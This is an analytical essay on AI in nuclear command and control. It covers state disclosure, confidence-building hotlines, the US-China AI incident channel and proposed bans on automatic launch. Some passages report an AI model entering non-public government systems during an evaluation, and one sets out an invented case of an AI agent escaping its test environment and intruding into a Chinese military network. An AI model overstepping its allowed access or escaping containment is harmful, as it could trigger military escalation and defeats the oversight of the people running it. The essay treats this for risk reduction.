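Few governments have disclosed much beyond their policies, and Britain deliberately withholds further detail. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Lord Coaker confirmed that only the prime minister can authorize the use of British nuclear weapons. He gave no further detail, citing a long-standing policy of not discussing nuclear command and control. In May 2025, an MP asked whether AI had supported nuclear operations or policy, and the ministry replied without saying whether it had. Another minister, Luke Pollard, gave a fuller reason in the ministry's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), after a question about safeguards for AI in the submarine force. He wrote that further comment would "prejudice the capability, security and effectiveness of the Armed Forces".

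The UK Ministry of Defence is more open about AI outside the nuclear forces. In February 2026 it told Parliament that AI could make several stages of targeting faster, more accurate and more consistent. It has also published rules for all defence AI, JSP 936, *Dependable AI*, which it cited in October 2025 as its framework for responsible use. But its *Electronic Warfare* (2026) states that the ministry does not routinely comment on the development, deployment or performance of AI projects. As for access, the UK Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026) records a minister's assurance that an independent Defence Nuclear Security Regulator oversees the security of the deterrent. That may reassure British legislators, but it gives foreign governments no information they can check.

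The United States publishes the most about AI and nuclear forces, with China a distant second, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States has named some functions for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services, in which AI is central to making sense of incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A reader can therefore infer that AI will process data relevant to nuclear decisions, but not which data it will process or what checks will apply.

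China's arms control white paper of November 2025 lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it is building. Most public information about China's nuclear command system still comes from secondary sources. India's defence ministry issued a long report on military AI in July 2022 that covers surveillance, command systems and autonomous weapons, but Saalman notes that the word "nuclear" does not appear in it. India also has a framework for trustworthy AI in defence, based on reliability, safety and transparency. South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* presents this framework as evidence that India's commitment is more than rhetoric.

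Saalman found that technical journals, the press and industry reports give fuller and more even coverage of AI's functions in all three countries than their governments do. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories would use its models, for work that included nuclear weapons security. Rivals read such reports too, so not disclosing a function may protect less than officials suppose. But contractors have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do, and a rival that relies on contractors' marketing may become more alarmed than it needs to be.

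### The argument for saying more

The case for greater openness rests on four premises: rivals misjudge each other's use of AI, disclosure would correct the mistake, rivals would believe the disclosure, and the benefit would exceed the cost.

Rivals are clearly uncertain about each other's military AI, but it is harder to show that they are mistaken, because outsiders cannot compare their beliefs with the classified facts. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, followed three years of meetings among experts from the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. It warns that poor information about what adversaries are doing will lead to wrong hypotheses. The best example comes from outside nuclear forces. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research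 showing that Chinese military researchers who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the US state. A government that mistakes a commercial success for a military one could easily make a similar mistake about a warning system.

Disclosure can reassure a rival only if the rival's fears are exaggerated. If China fears that the United States can track its mobile launchers, an honest account would calm it only if the United States cannot, and would otherwise confirm the fear. Disclosure is more likely to reassure when it concerns early warning, because a rival benefits when the other side's software is good at rejecting false alarms. Accurate information about a poor system would still be alarming, though it might persuade the rival to give more notice of its own missile tests.

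Adversaries may not believe a country's promises about military AI. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival, and much of their reasoning applies to smaller promises. One way to make a commitment credible is to make it hard to abandon, for example through a public promise that voters would punish a leader for breaking. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would do this when the promise was made to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit from breaking it. A government's aims can also change with its personnel, so a sincere statement may not hold after the people who made it leave. The wording of the US pledge changed between 2022 and 2026, and China's white paper was vaguer about human control than the joint statement China had made with the United States a year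 earlier.

However, rivals may not need to be fully convinced. Patell and Guest argue that when adversaries are already unsure of a state's abilities and intentions, a modest increase in their confidence may be enough to keep them from extreme measures. Detail probably helps, because a rival can compare a description of functions and tests, unlike a slogan, with contracts, technical papers and its own spies' reports, and a false account would have to be consistent with all of them.

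### How openness can make a state less safe

The last premise, that the benefit exceeds the cost, is the hardest to establish. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why with a model of two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. Both would save money and danger by agreeing that the first will not arm. The agreement holds only if the first state would lose more by cheating than it would gain, which the model expresses, in slightly simplified notation, as:

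δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side of the formula represents the temptation to cheat. G is what the arming state would gain from new weapons, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and k is the programme's cost. On the left side, S is the total value that the deal saves for the two states, which is the most the monitoring state could offer as a reward for compliance. An arming state that cheats loses this reward if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the monitoring state detects the programme first, which happens with probability τ. Both sides of the formula include δ, a number below one, because states value the future less than the present.

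Spies and satellites provide some transparency (τ) without any cooperation. If τ is high enough, the states can make a deal without opening anything to inspectors. Otherwise the arming state has to admit inspectors or report on itself until τ meets what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If openness revealed only whether the state was arming, enough openness would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

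Openness usually reveals more than whether a state is complying. An inspector looking for banned weapons at a base may also learn how to attack it. A deal must therefore limit openness so that the monitoring state does not learn enough to prefer attacking, or building up its own forces, to keeping the agreement. If exposing cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

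Iraq faced a severe trade-off between transparency and security. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both hid those programmes and protected him. The United States was then trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. The trade-off can also be mild. In the 1980s the United States first proposed letting inspectors of intermediate-range missiles go anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Narrower inspections gave both sides enough assurance to conclude the INF Treaty.

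The model is about weapons, but it also applies to a promise to keep officers in charge of warning software. A state could break that promise by changing a few settings, so cheating would be easy, and a rival would be unlikely to detect it without the state's cooperation. To be sure the promise was being kept, the rival would need deep access, which would also expose the weaknesses of the classifier and perhaps of the whole warning network.

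*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the theory to technology with both military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreements are hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell military use from civilian use and the technology is used across much of the armed forces and the economy, a combination they call a "dead zone". They studied 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to agree limits on almost every one in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons. AI for sorting sensor data seems to belong there too, since similar software serves civilian, conventional and nuclear purposes.

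Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a system and report only whether the state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to be impartial and keep secrets, which the Iraqi experience would make difficult. The trade-off is a weaker objection to some disclosures than to others. When a state voluntarily describes its tests, a rival does not have to stake its security on the description, so the disclosure need not be good enough to expose cheating. Its benefits only have to outweigh the harm from what it reveals. That is plausible for policy, functions and testing methods, but much less so for detailed results or foreign access.

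### Whether ambiguity deters

Besides protecting a system from attack, secrecy may make a state safer by leaving its enemies unsure what it can do. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Admiralty considered this acceptable only while other countries did not know. Likewise, an enemy that does not know how often a warning classifier misses launches has to plan for the possibility that the classifier will catch them all.

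A state may also need to keep a strong system secret. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a state may conceal its strengths, even at the risk of war, because an opponent that knew of them could prepare countermeasures. The same concern applies to AI. Saalman reports that the Tsinghua researchers who wrote about Chinese fears of US tracking also suggested that a state could protect its missiles by attacking or deceiving the enemy's detection devices. Either would be easier if the state understood those devices better.

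A bolder version of the argument is that rivals should be left to wonder whether retaliation is automatic. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an experimental study, found some evidence, even among policymakers, that automated launch systems may make nuclear threats more credible or effective. But a system can hardly strengthen a threat if the target has not heard of it, so this finding supports announcing automation rather than being vague about it. Automating launch would also mean abandoning the promise of human control and accepting a greater danger of launch by mistake.

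Deterrence depends on a rival's belief that retaliation would follow an attack. A state can support that belief by showing that its submarines or mobile missiles would survive, and it can do so without hiding who gives the order to retaliate. Ambiguity about automation adds little to deterrence, and may cause a rival that assumes the worst to speed up its own warning and response. Coe and Vaynman reject the often-cited claim that Iraq kept its weapons programmes ambiguous to deter Iran, citing research that found no evidence for it and a good deal against it. On balance, deterrence justifies hiding how well a warning system performs and where it fails, but it is a poor reason for refusing to say whether a person must confirm an alert.

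### National declarations

Several proposals would have states make such disclosures in a regular form. Su and colleagues recommend that each nuclear-armed state issue a national declaration that outlines its strategy for integrating AI and commits it to safe and responsible use in the nuclear domain. They add that the UN Security Council could endorse these commitments, and that states might later share good practice on safety. The Future of Life Institute would have the five recognized nuclear-weapon states publish their nuclear doctrines, including how AI bears on command and control. This resembles the appeal in resolution 80/23 for published policies. However, the institute thinks demands for transparency about algorithms may be "utopian" and leaves that goal to the distant future. In the meantime, it would promote explainability, meaning that a state's own operators can understand how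 its software reached a result.

Both proposals leave the level of detail largely open. A declaration that only repeated the pledge of human control would be very easy to make and would change very little. A more useful one would list the functions in which the state uses AI and those in which it has ruled AI out, specify which alerts need a second source of evidence, and describe how the state tests its software before use and after each update. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that the United States develop a method for assessing the risks of AI in NC3, including automation bias and exploitable software flaws. The United States could include the method in a declaration and keep the findings classified.

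Some safety gains don't depend on disclosure. In a statement on nuclear safeguards, the European Leadership Network (2026) called on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its protections against mistaken or unauthorized use, for instance through internal fail-safe reviews, which need no negotiation, treaty or verification. A review that finds a fault in a warning classifier makes everyone safer even if the state never discloses it. The state could declare that it had completed a review and when the next was due, which would give rivals some information about its practices without revealing the fault.

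States would also need to use terms the same way in their declarations. China and the United States mean different things by NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), and a state that counts only machine learning as AI could truthfully deny using AI while running software that another state would call AI. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states already have a joint glossary of nuclear terms, which the Future of Life Institute suggests extending to AI. This would reveal no secrets, and without it even a careful declaration could mislead readers in another language.

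## Hotlines, incident notices and other confidence-building measures

Hotlines and incident notices are meant to give a rival an explanation within minutes, for example when it has just lost contact with a missile brigade. Governments have more time to publish their policies and test methods. Hotlines and incident notices are confidence-building measures (CBMs), so a state that ignores them faces no penalty. Even so, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, has outlived every treaty that limited the two countries' strategic missiles.

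### How a measure works without trust

Notices of missile tests illustrate how confidence-building measures work. A state that is about to test an unarmed missile tells its rival when and where it will launch. It has good reason to be truthful, because a surprised rival might mistake the test for an attack. The rival doesn't have to trust the sender, since it can check by satellite whether the missile rises at the stated time and place. A record of accurate notices makes later ones easier to believe and makes an unannounced launch stand out. Neither state can force the other to continue, but a state that stops sending notices can expect its rival to stop too.

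This reasoning applies only to wars that neither side wants. A government planning a surprise attack would readily send a false reassurance first, so a prudent recipient weighs a notice alongside data from its own sensors.

Brookings, a think tank in Washington, distinguishes measures that make AI-powered military crises less likely from measures that limit the harm once a crisis has begun. Rules for how drones approach foreign warships would help prevent crises, while a hotline mostly helps contain them.

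### What the Cold War measures did

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. It carried text rather than voice because text leaves a record and gives translators time. Operators tested it every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the US fleet and could have seen the aircraft take off without knowing why. Washington used the line again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

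The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. US and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, not to simulate attacks on its ships, and to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. Naval officers met every year to review incidents. These meetings attracted little publicity, which probably helped them continue after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

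In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Duty officers there exchange standard forms, such as notices of missile launches, at any hour and without involving their leaders. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US election, to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the vote. The message arrived, but it was an accusation rather than an accident report, and no channel can make a government admit to an operation it ordered.

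The Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, covers conventional forces in Europe. Its members exchange data on their forces every year, announce large exercises in advance and accept a few inspections. In February 2022 Ukraine used one of its procedures to ask Russia to explain the troops near the border. Russia did not explain, and invaded within two weeks. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces. The document did not deter Russia, but the refusal to answer was informative. As War on the Rocks notes of CBMs in general, a departure from expected behaviour can serve as early warning.

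A notice can also fail inside the government that receives it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

### Proposals for AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre drew on the naval precedent in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, which would set out how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near another country's forces. They also suggested marking these craft, keeping them out of certain areas, holding talks between armed forces and being open about testing. Finally, they proposed that countries commit to keeping people in control of nuclear launches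 and not putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms.

The analogy with ships is good but incomplete. A captain can apply the spirit of a rule in an unexpected situation, but an autonomous boat will follow the rule only if its engineers programmed it to and its sensors recognize the situation. The agreement would also barely address software that has no vessel to mark and crosses borders undetected.

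A wider menu came from Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study that the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, carried out for the US State Department. Participants in its discussions and table-top exercise suggested measures of four kinds: limits on AI in particular military systems, shared standards for safety and responsible use, better crisis communication, and education and exchange of knowledge. The study arranges them on twelve scales. Each runs from steps that need little effort and little international collaboration to steps that need a lot of both, with an example at each end. The three scales for crisis communication look like this:

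| Measure | Least effort and collaboration | In between | Most effort and collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication channels | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident | Links between regional commanders, operational staff or heads of state | The US president speaks to the Russian and Chinese leaders on a shared hotline |
| AI emergency teams | One agency forms a crisis team | National, bilateral or allied teams | Teams from several countries work together in a crisis |
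| Attribution of attacks on AI systems | An official names the attacker | National, bilateral or allied centres | An international body does the forensic work |

The scales have no numerical scores and do not rate how much danger a measure would remove, so a measure's position on them is a poor guide to its value. The WhatsApp message might arrive an hour before anyone could arrange a three-way call, and publicly naming an attacker takes an official very little effort but could make the crisis worse.

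The most recent proposals are narrower. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published them in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the dialogue to mutual interest, not mutual trust. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicit red lines (effectively bans on particular uses), a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use the hotline to say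 that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation before the other side treated it as deliberate.

Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas, but within weeks the two presidents agreed to a channel that resembles Jiang's hotline, except that nothing in the published text makes it military.

### The US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel

The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China as treating the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, as it had once used climate talks, and the United States as wanting a specialized channel for managing risk. There was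 no second round. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the channel's end mainly to how the US side staffed it, which left it unable to survive the change of administration.

Trump and Xi agreed to start again when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and US officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The Chinese account, *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (Zhang, 2026), mentions AI in a single sentence.

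The agreement came at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. They create a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and China's State Council expected it "in" November. Neither text defines an incident or mentions nuclear weapons. Trump had shown limited enthusiasm before the summit, when, AFP reported, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

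In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel would let either government alert the other directly to a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should follow an alert. China's public summary omitted the work on testing.

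The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US government had tightened its controls on AI chips that week. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate round of the dialogue or the opening of the channel, although they may count the Shenzhen talks as the promised exchange. Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

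The two militaries have done more, though not specifically on AI. In September the governments also agreed to speed up work on a crisis communication memorandum. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss channels for exchanging information quickly, but that the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Later that month the two navies held talks in Shanghai under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement for avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the navies reviewed how each side had applied the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, much as US and Soviet officers once did.

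Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes basing the AI dialogue on this naval model. A standing body would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. It would have subgroups for technical, industry and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would continue to handle military AI that operates in the physical world. The proposal would supply most of what the September agreement lacks, but it needs officials who meet regularly, and the Geneva talks never led to regular meetings.

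Defining an incident will be hard, as a near miss in the spring of 2026 shows. According to a CNN report summarized by the Slovenian news site 24ur, US forces attacking Iran had planned to intercept and board a Chinese ship. An analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public and classified material and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report, which officers tend to trust. Aircraft and troops were ready to go when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the mistake.

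Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays and has given little attention to this real incident. The incident would also have been an awkward case for the new channel, because no model escaped or attacked anything and China had no reason to know that a boarding was planned. A definition limited to malfunctions with effects abroad would exclude it. If the troops had boarded the ship, however, Washington's most useful message would have been that it had acted on a false report, which few governments would want to admit.

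### An incident minute by minute

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI agent running on an American model gets into a network linking a Chinese command post to a missile brigade during a period of tension over Taiwan. Something like this first step has happened. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise.

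At minute 0 the agent changes the settings on a relay, and messages to the brigade begin to arrive late. At minute 1 the network's automated defences cut the relay off. This is sensible, but it also removes one of the command post's links to the brigade, which an enemy preparing a strike would want. The agent moves to another relay.

By minute 5, Chinese analysts can see that the commands are coming too fast for a human hacker. The traffic comes from rented servers in a third country, and the agent's behaviour suggests an American model. The analysts can't tell from this who, if anyone, gave the order. The source could be US Cyber Command, a company's test gone wrong, a criminal using a stolen model, or another state that wants the two countries to fight.

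At minute 8, engineers at an American company notice that one of their agents has left its test environment and is active at an address in China. They don't know that the address belongs to the military. If they know which government watch centre to call, they reach it at minute 12. The duty officer can wait for more facts or send an incomplete notice straight away.

The officer sends the short notice at minute 15, and the Chinese side acknowledges it a minute later. At minute 22 the company cuts off the agent's access, and a longer notice follows with the technical details. At minute 30 the Chinese analysts confirm that the agent has stopped. A missile fired from the United States at minute 0 could be landing by then, so Chinese leaders who feared a strike would have had to decide how to respond with only the short notice. Most of the delays in this timetable are also optimistically short.

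The short notice needs the time, the addresses the agent is using, and a code to prove which government sent it. It should state that the sender did not order the operation, or that it is still finding out. At minute 15 the sender probably won't know yet, and a denial that proved false would discredit everything it sent later. The notice should also state whether US forces have changed their alert level, ask China not to strike back at the servers, and give a time for the next message. It should not ask what damage the agent has done. The answer would reveal which relays the brigade depends on, so China would be unlikely to give it, and the request might look like spying.

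The company knows most about the agent, but it can give no assurance about the US government's intentions. The president can, but may take too long to reach and brief. A duty officer with standing authority to send facts would be a better sender, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have worked that way for decades. The Treasury, whose secretary leads on the AI talks, has no part in running nuclear forces. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI policy, but the armed forces run the brigade's network. A notice sent only to the ministry could fail to reach the people who need it, as Norway's did in 1995.

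Whether China should believe the notice depends on how likely a guilty government would be to send the same one. In the notation of probability,

odds of an accident after the notice = odds before it × P(notice | accident) ÷ P(notice | attack)

Suppose that Chinese analysts think an accident and an attack equally likely, that an innocent government would send a simple denial 90 per cent of the time, and that an attacker would send one 60 per cent of the time. Receiving a denial would then raise the probability of an accident from 50 to only 60 per cent, which would do little to reassure the analysts. Now suppose the notice also includes the passwords the agent is using and a list of every machine it has entered. An attacker would rarely disclose these, because China could use them to remove the agent everywhere. If an attacker would send such a notice 5 per cent of the time and an innocent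 government still 90 per cent, receiving it would raise the probability of an accident to about 95 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a notice should include details that an attacker would be much less likely than an innocent government to reveal.

Stopping the agent ends the damage, but it may not convince an accuser, because it also proves that someone in the United States could control the agent, which is what the accuser would allege. The US government would do better to give China the details before the company shuts the agent down, so that Chinese engineers can do part of the work of stopping it.

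### Where a channel would fail

In the scenario, people had half an hour. Jiang warns of a faster case, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country's software treats the response as an attack. Participants in the study by Wehsener and colleagues compared such "flash wars" to the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused on stock markets. A hotline between people cannot interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds. It can only help them decide what to do next, if the software has left them any decisions to make. A hotline is therefore more useful if both countries confine their automated defences to their own networks.

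Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow, voluntary channel that is used regularly and covers only shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft and misuse by non-state groups. Attacks that are clearly the work of a state would be handled elsewhere. This limit makes political sense, since a channel full of accusations would soon close. But a government may need weeks to establish who was behind an intrusion, and a notice is most useful in the first minutes. The channel would therefore have to accept notices of any serious incident at first, then refer the incident elsewhere if it turned out to be a state attack.

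The Chinese government may also not answer a hotline call. It refused a US call on the military crisis line in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off the Atlantic coast. In August 2022 it had suspended military contacts in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* notes that the maritime safety meetings, which stopped at the same time, resumed only in April 2024. The contacts ended when an accident was more likely, which is almost the reverse of how a safety measure should work.

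Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes China's slowness to respond to American hotline messages to hierarchy. Junior officers have little power to act on their own, and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Dislike of private channels does not seem to be the reason. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), China typically favours private, bilateral communication when it is truly worried about escalation. A channel could allow for the delay by requiring the duty officer in Beijing only to confirm that a message had arrived and pass it up. The leadership could then read it without having to answer.

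Relations between the two armed forces have improved since then. In July 2026 a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, said the United States was repairing "a once broken military-to-military channel" and making steady progress (Stars and Stripes, 2026). But he spoke at a celebration of the Chinese army's anniversary, and a good year for diplomacy is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis over Taiwan.

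Finally, talks can become an end in themselves. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating CBMs may crowd out the practical benefits they were meant to bring. This is a real risk for a dialogue that one side values partly as a sign of good relations, and that both can announce at a summit without having agreed on what an incident is. A fair test is whether the channel carries messages. Hourly tests kept the 1963 hotline working through long periods when nobody needed it. The two governments could begin with a daily test message and a joint review of one past incident. The near-boarding of the ship by US forces would be a good choice because the danger has passed and nobody was hurt, though Washington would have to discuss the mistake with the country it nearly harmed.

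## Bans on particular uses and how they could be checked

A ban would prevent some kinds of incident if states kept to it, whereas a hotline helps governments deal with an incident that has already begun. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines arms control broadly enough to cover the features, applications and delivery systems of weapons as well as the weapons themselves. A ban could therefore prohibit AI from performing a particular task, states from fielding a particular weapon, or their forces from committing a particular act.

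No ban on particular uses of AI in nuclear weapons exists. Perry World House notes that governments have fairly easily disavowed algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not formally renounced them. On ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi declined to call even the 2024 US-Chinese statement an agreement, because it showed only that the two countries had the same intent. The more serious proposals are narrower than a ban on any AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which would be the simplest to write but would also forbid software that catches false alarms.

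### What each ban would forbid

A task-based ban would prohibit AI from authorizing a nuclear launch. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) describes a version that would rule out any automatic trigger, including a "dead hand" that retaliates by itself. AI could still issue warnings, draft options and relay orders.

A state could comply with the letter of this ban by employing an officer who approves whatever the software recommends. Human approval failed as a safeguard in 2003, when US Patriot air-defence crews mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the crews had the final say on firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. A state could also claim that its trigger was a timer or a set of fixed rules rather than AI. A well-drafted ban would therefore cover automatic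 launch by any technology and require approval from someone who can examine the evidence and has the authority to refuse.

A ban based on the type of weapon would keep nuclear warheads off vehicles that have no crew. CNAS would apply it to autonomous or remotely piloted submarines, fighters and bombers that are built to return, but not to missiles, bombs and torpedoes, which have always travelled to their targets with nobody aboard. The rationale is that a crew can physically prevent a launch if the software fails or a hacker takes over the radio link. But the ban would not affect AI in command posts, and a state could get round it with aircraft that can fly with or without a crew. The US Air Force has described its B-21 bomber as able to accommodate uncrewed flight, although the general in charge of its bombers said in 2016 that he planned on a crew. A rival cannot tell from looking at a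 B-21 on a runway whether it will fly with a crew.

A ban on conduct would forbid AI-run attacks on another state's NC3. Melanie Sisson proposes a mild form, under which a person could still start such a cyberattack but an AI could not. Stronger forms have precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points out that many arms control agreements forbid interference with the satellites and other means by which a rival monitors compliance. Su and colleagues suggest learning from the 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, in which the two sides promised not to interfere with each other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment.

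A ban on particular conduct leaves states free to own the tools of attack and, usually, to spy. This is its main weakness, because hidden software that copies a rival's messages can often block them too. A state could fully prepare an attack and call it intelligence gathering. It could have a person approve an open-ended campaign once, then let AI choose the time and place of each strike. It could also disable a satellite that carries both conventional and nuclear traffic, then deny targeting the nuclear part.

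### Perimeter

Perimeter is a good test of the ban by task because accounts differ on how much the system does by itself. Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer, interviewed people who had designed and operated it. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), he wrote that the General Staff would activate it in a crisis by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station's instruments then registered nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff, it would compose a launch order and transmit it to special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting a signal that fired the missiles without any action by their crews. A small team at the station would have to carry out some mechanical steps, but the rest was automatic.

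*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a later account, includes the same rockets but describes much less automation. The leadership would first issue a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. The command would also authorize a reserve post to order retaliation if it confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed making this last step automatic during a "threatening period" and telling the enemy that they had done so. Soviet documents show that the idea had too little support and that the system never operated in that mode. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for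 Action?* also describes Perimeter as not totally automatic, drawing on the recollections of Valery Yarynich, who helped build it.

A ban that mentions only AI would not cover Perimeter on either account, because the system needs only pressure sensors and a few fixed rules. A ban on automatic triggers would forbid the mode that Soviet leaders rejected but allow the arrangement Podvig describes. The system in Blair's account is harder to classify, since people are present but apparently only to carry out a procedure. It would violate a ban that required a person with the authority to refuse. That wording would still let a government delegate the decision in advance. Blair notes that US commanders had authority to retaliate in similar circumstances from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

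Forbidding Perimeter could also make Russian leaders quicker to launch on warning. Former Soviet officers have said that the system was meant to relieve pressure on Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning if they were sure that retaliation would follow. But a 2016 analysis from RAND, an American research institute, treats a false indication of attack by the "Dead Hand" as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war. A reserve post run by officers keeps most of the reassurance and avoids the worst of that danger. If Podvig is right, banning only the automatic mode would not take away anything Russia has ever used.

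### Poseidon and dual-capable drones

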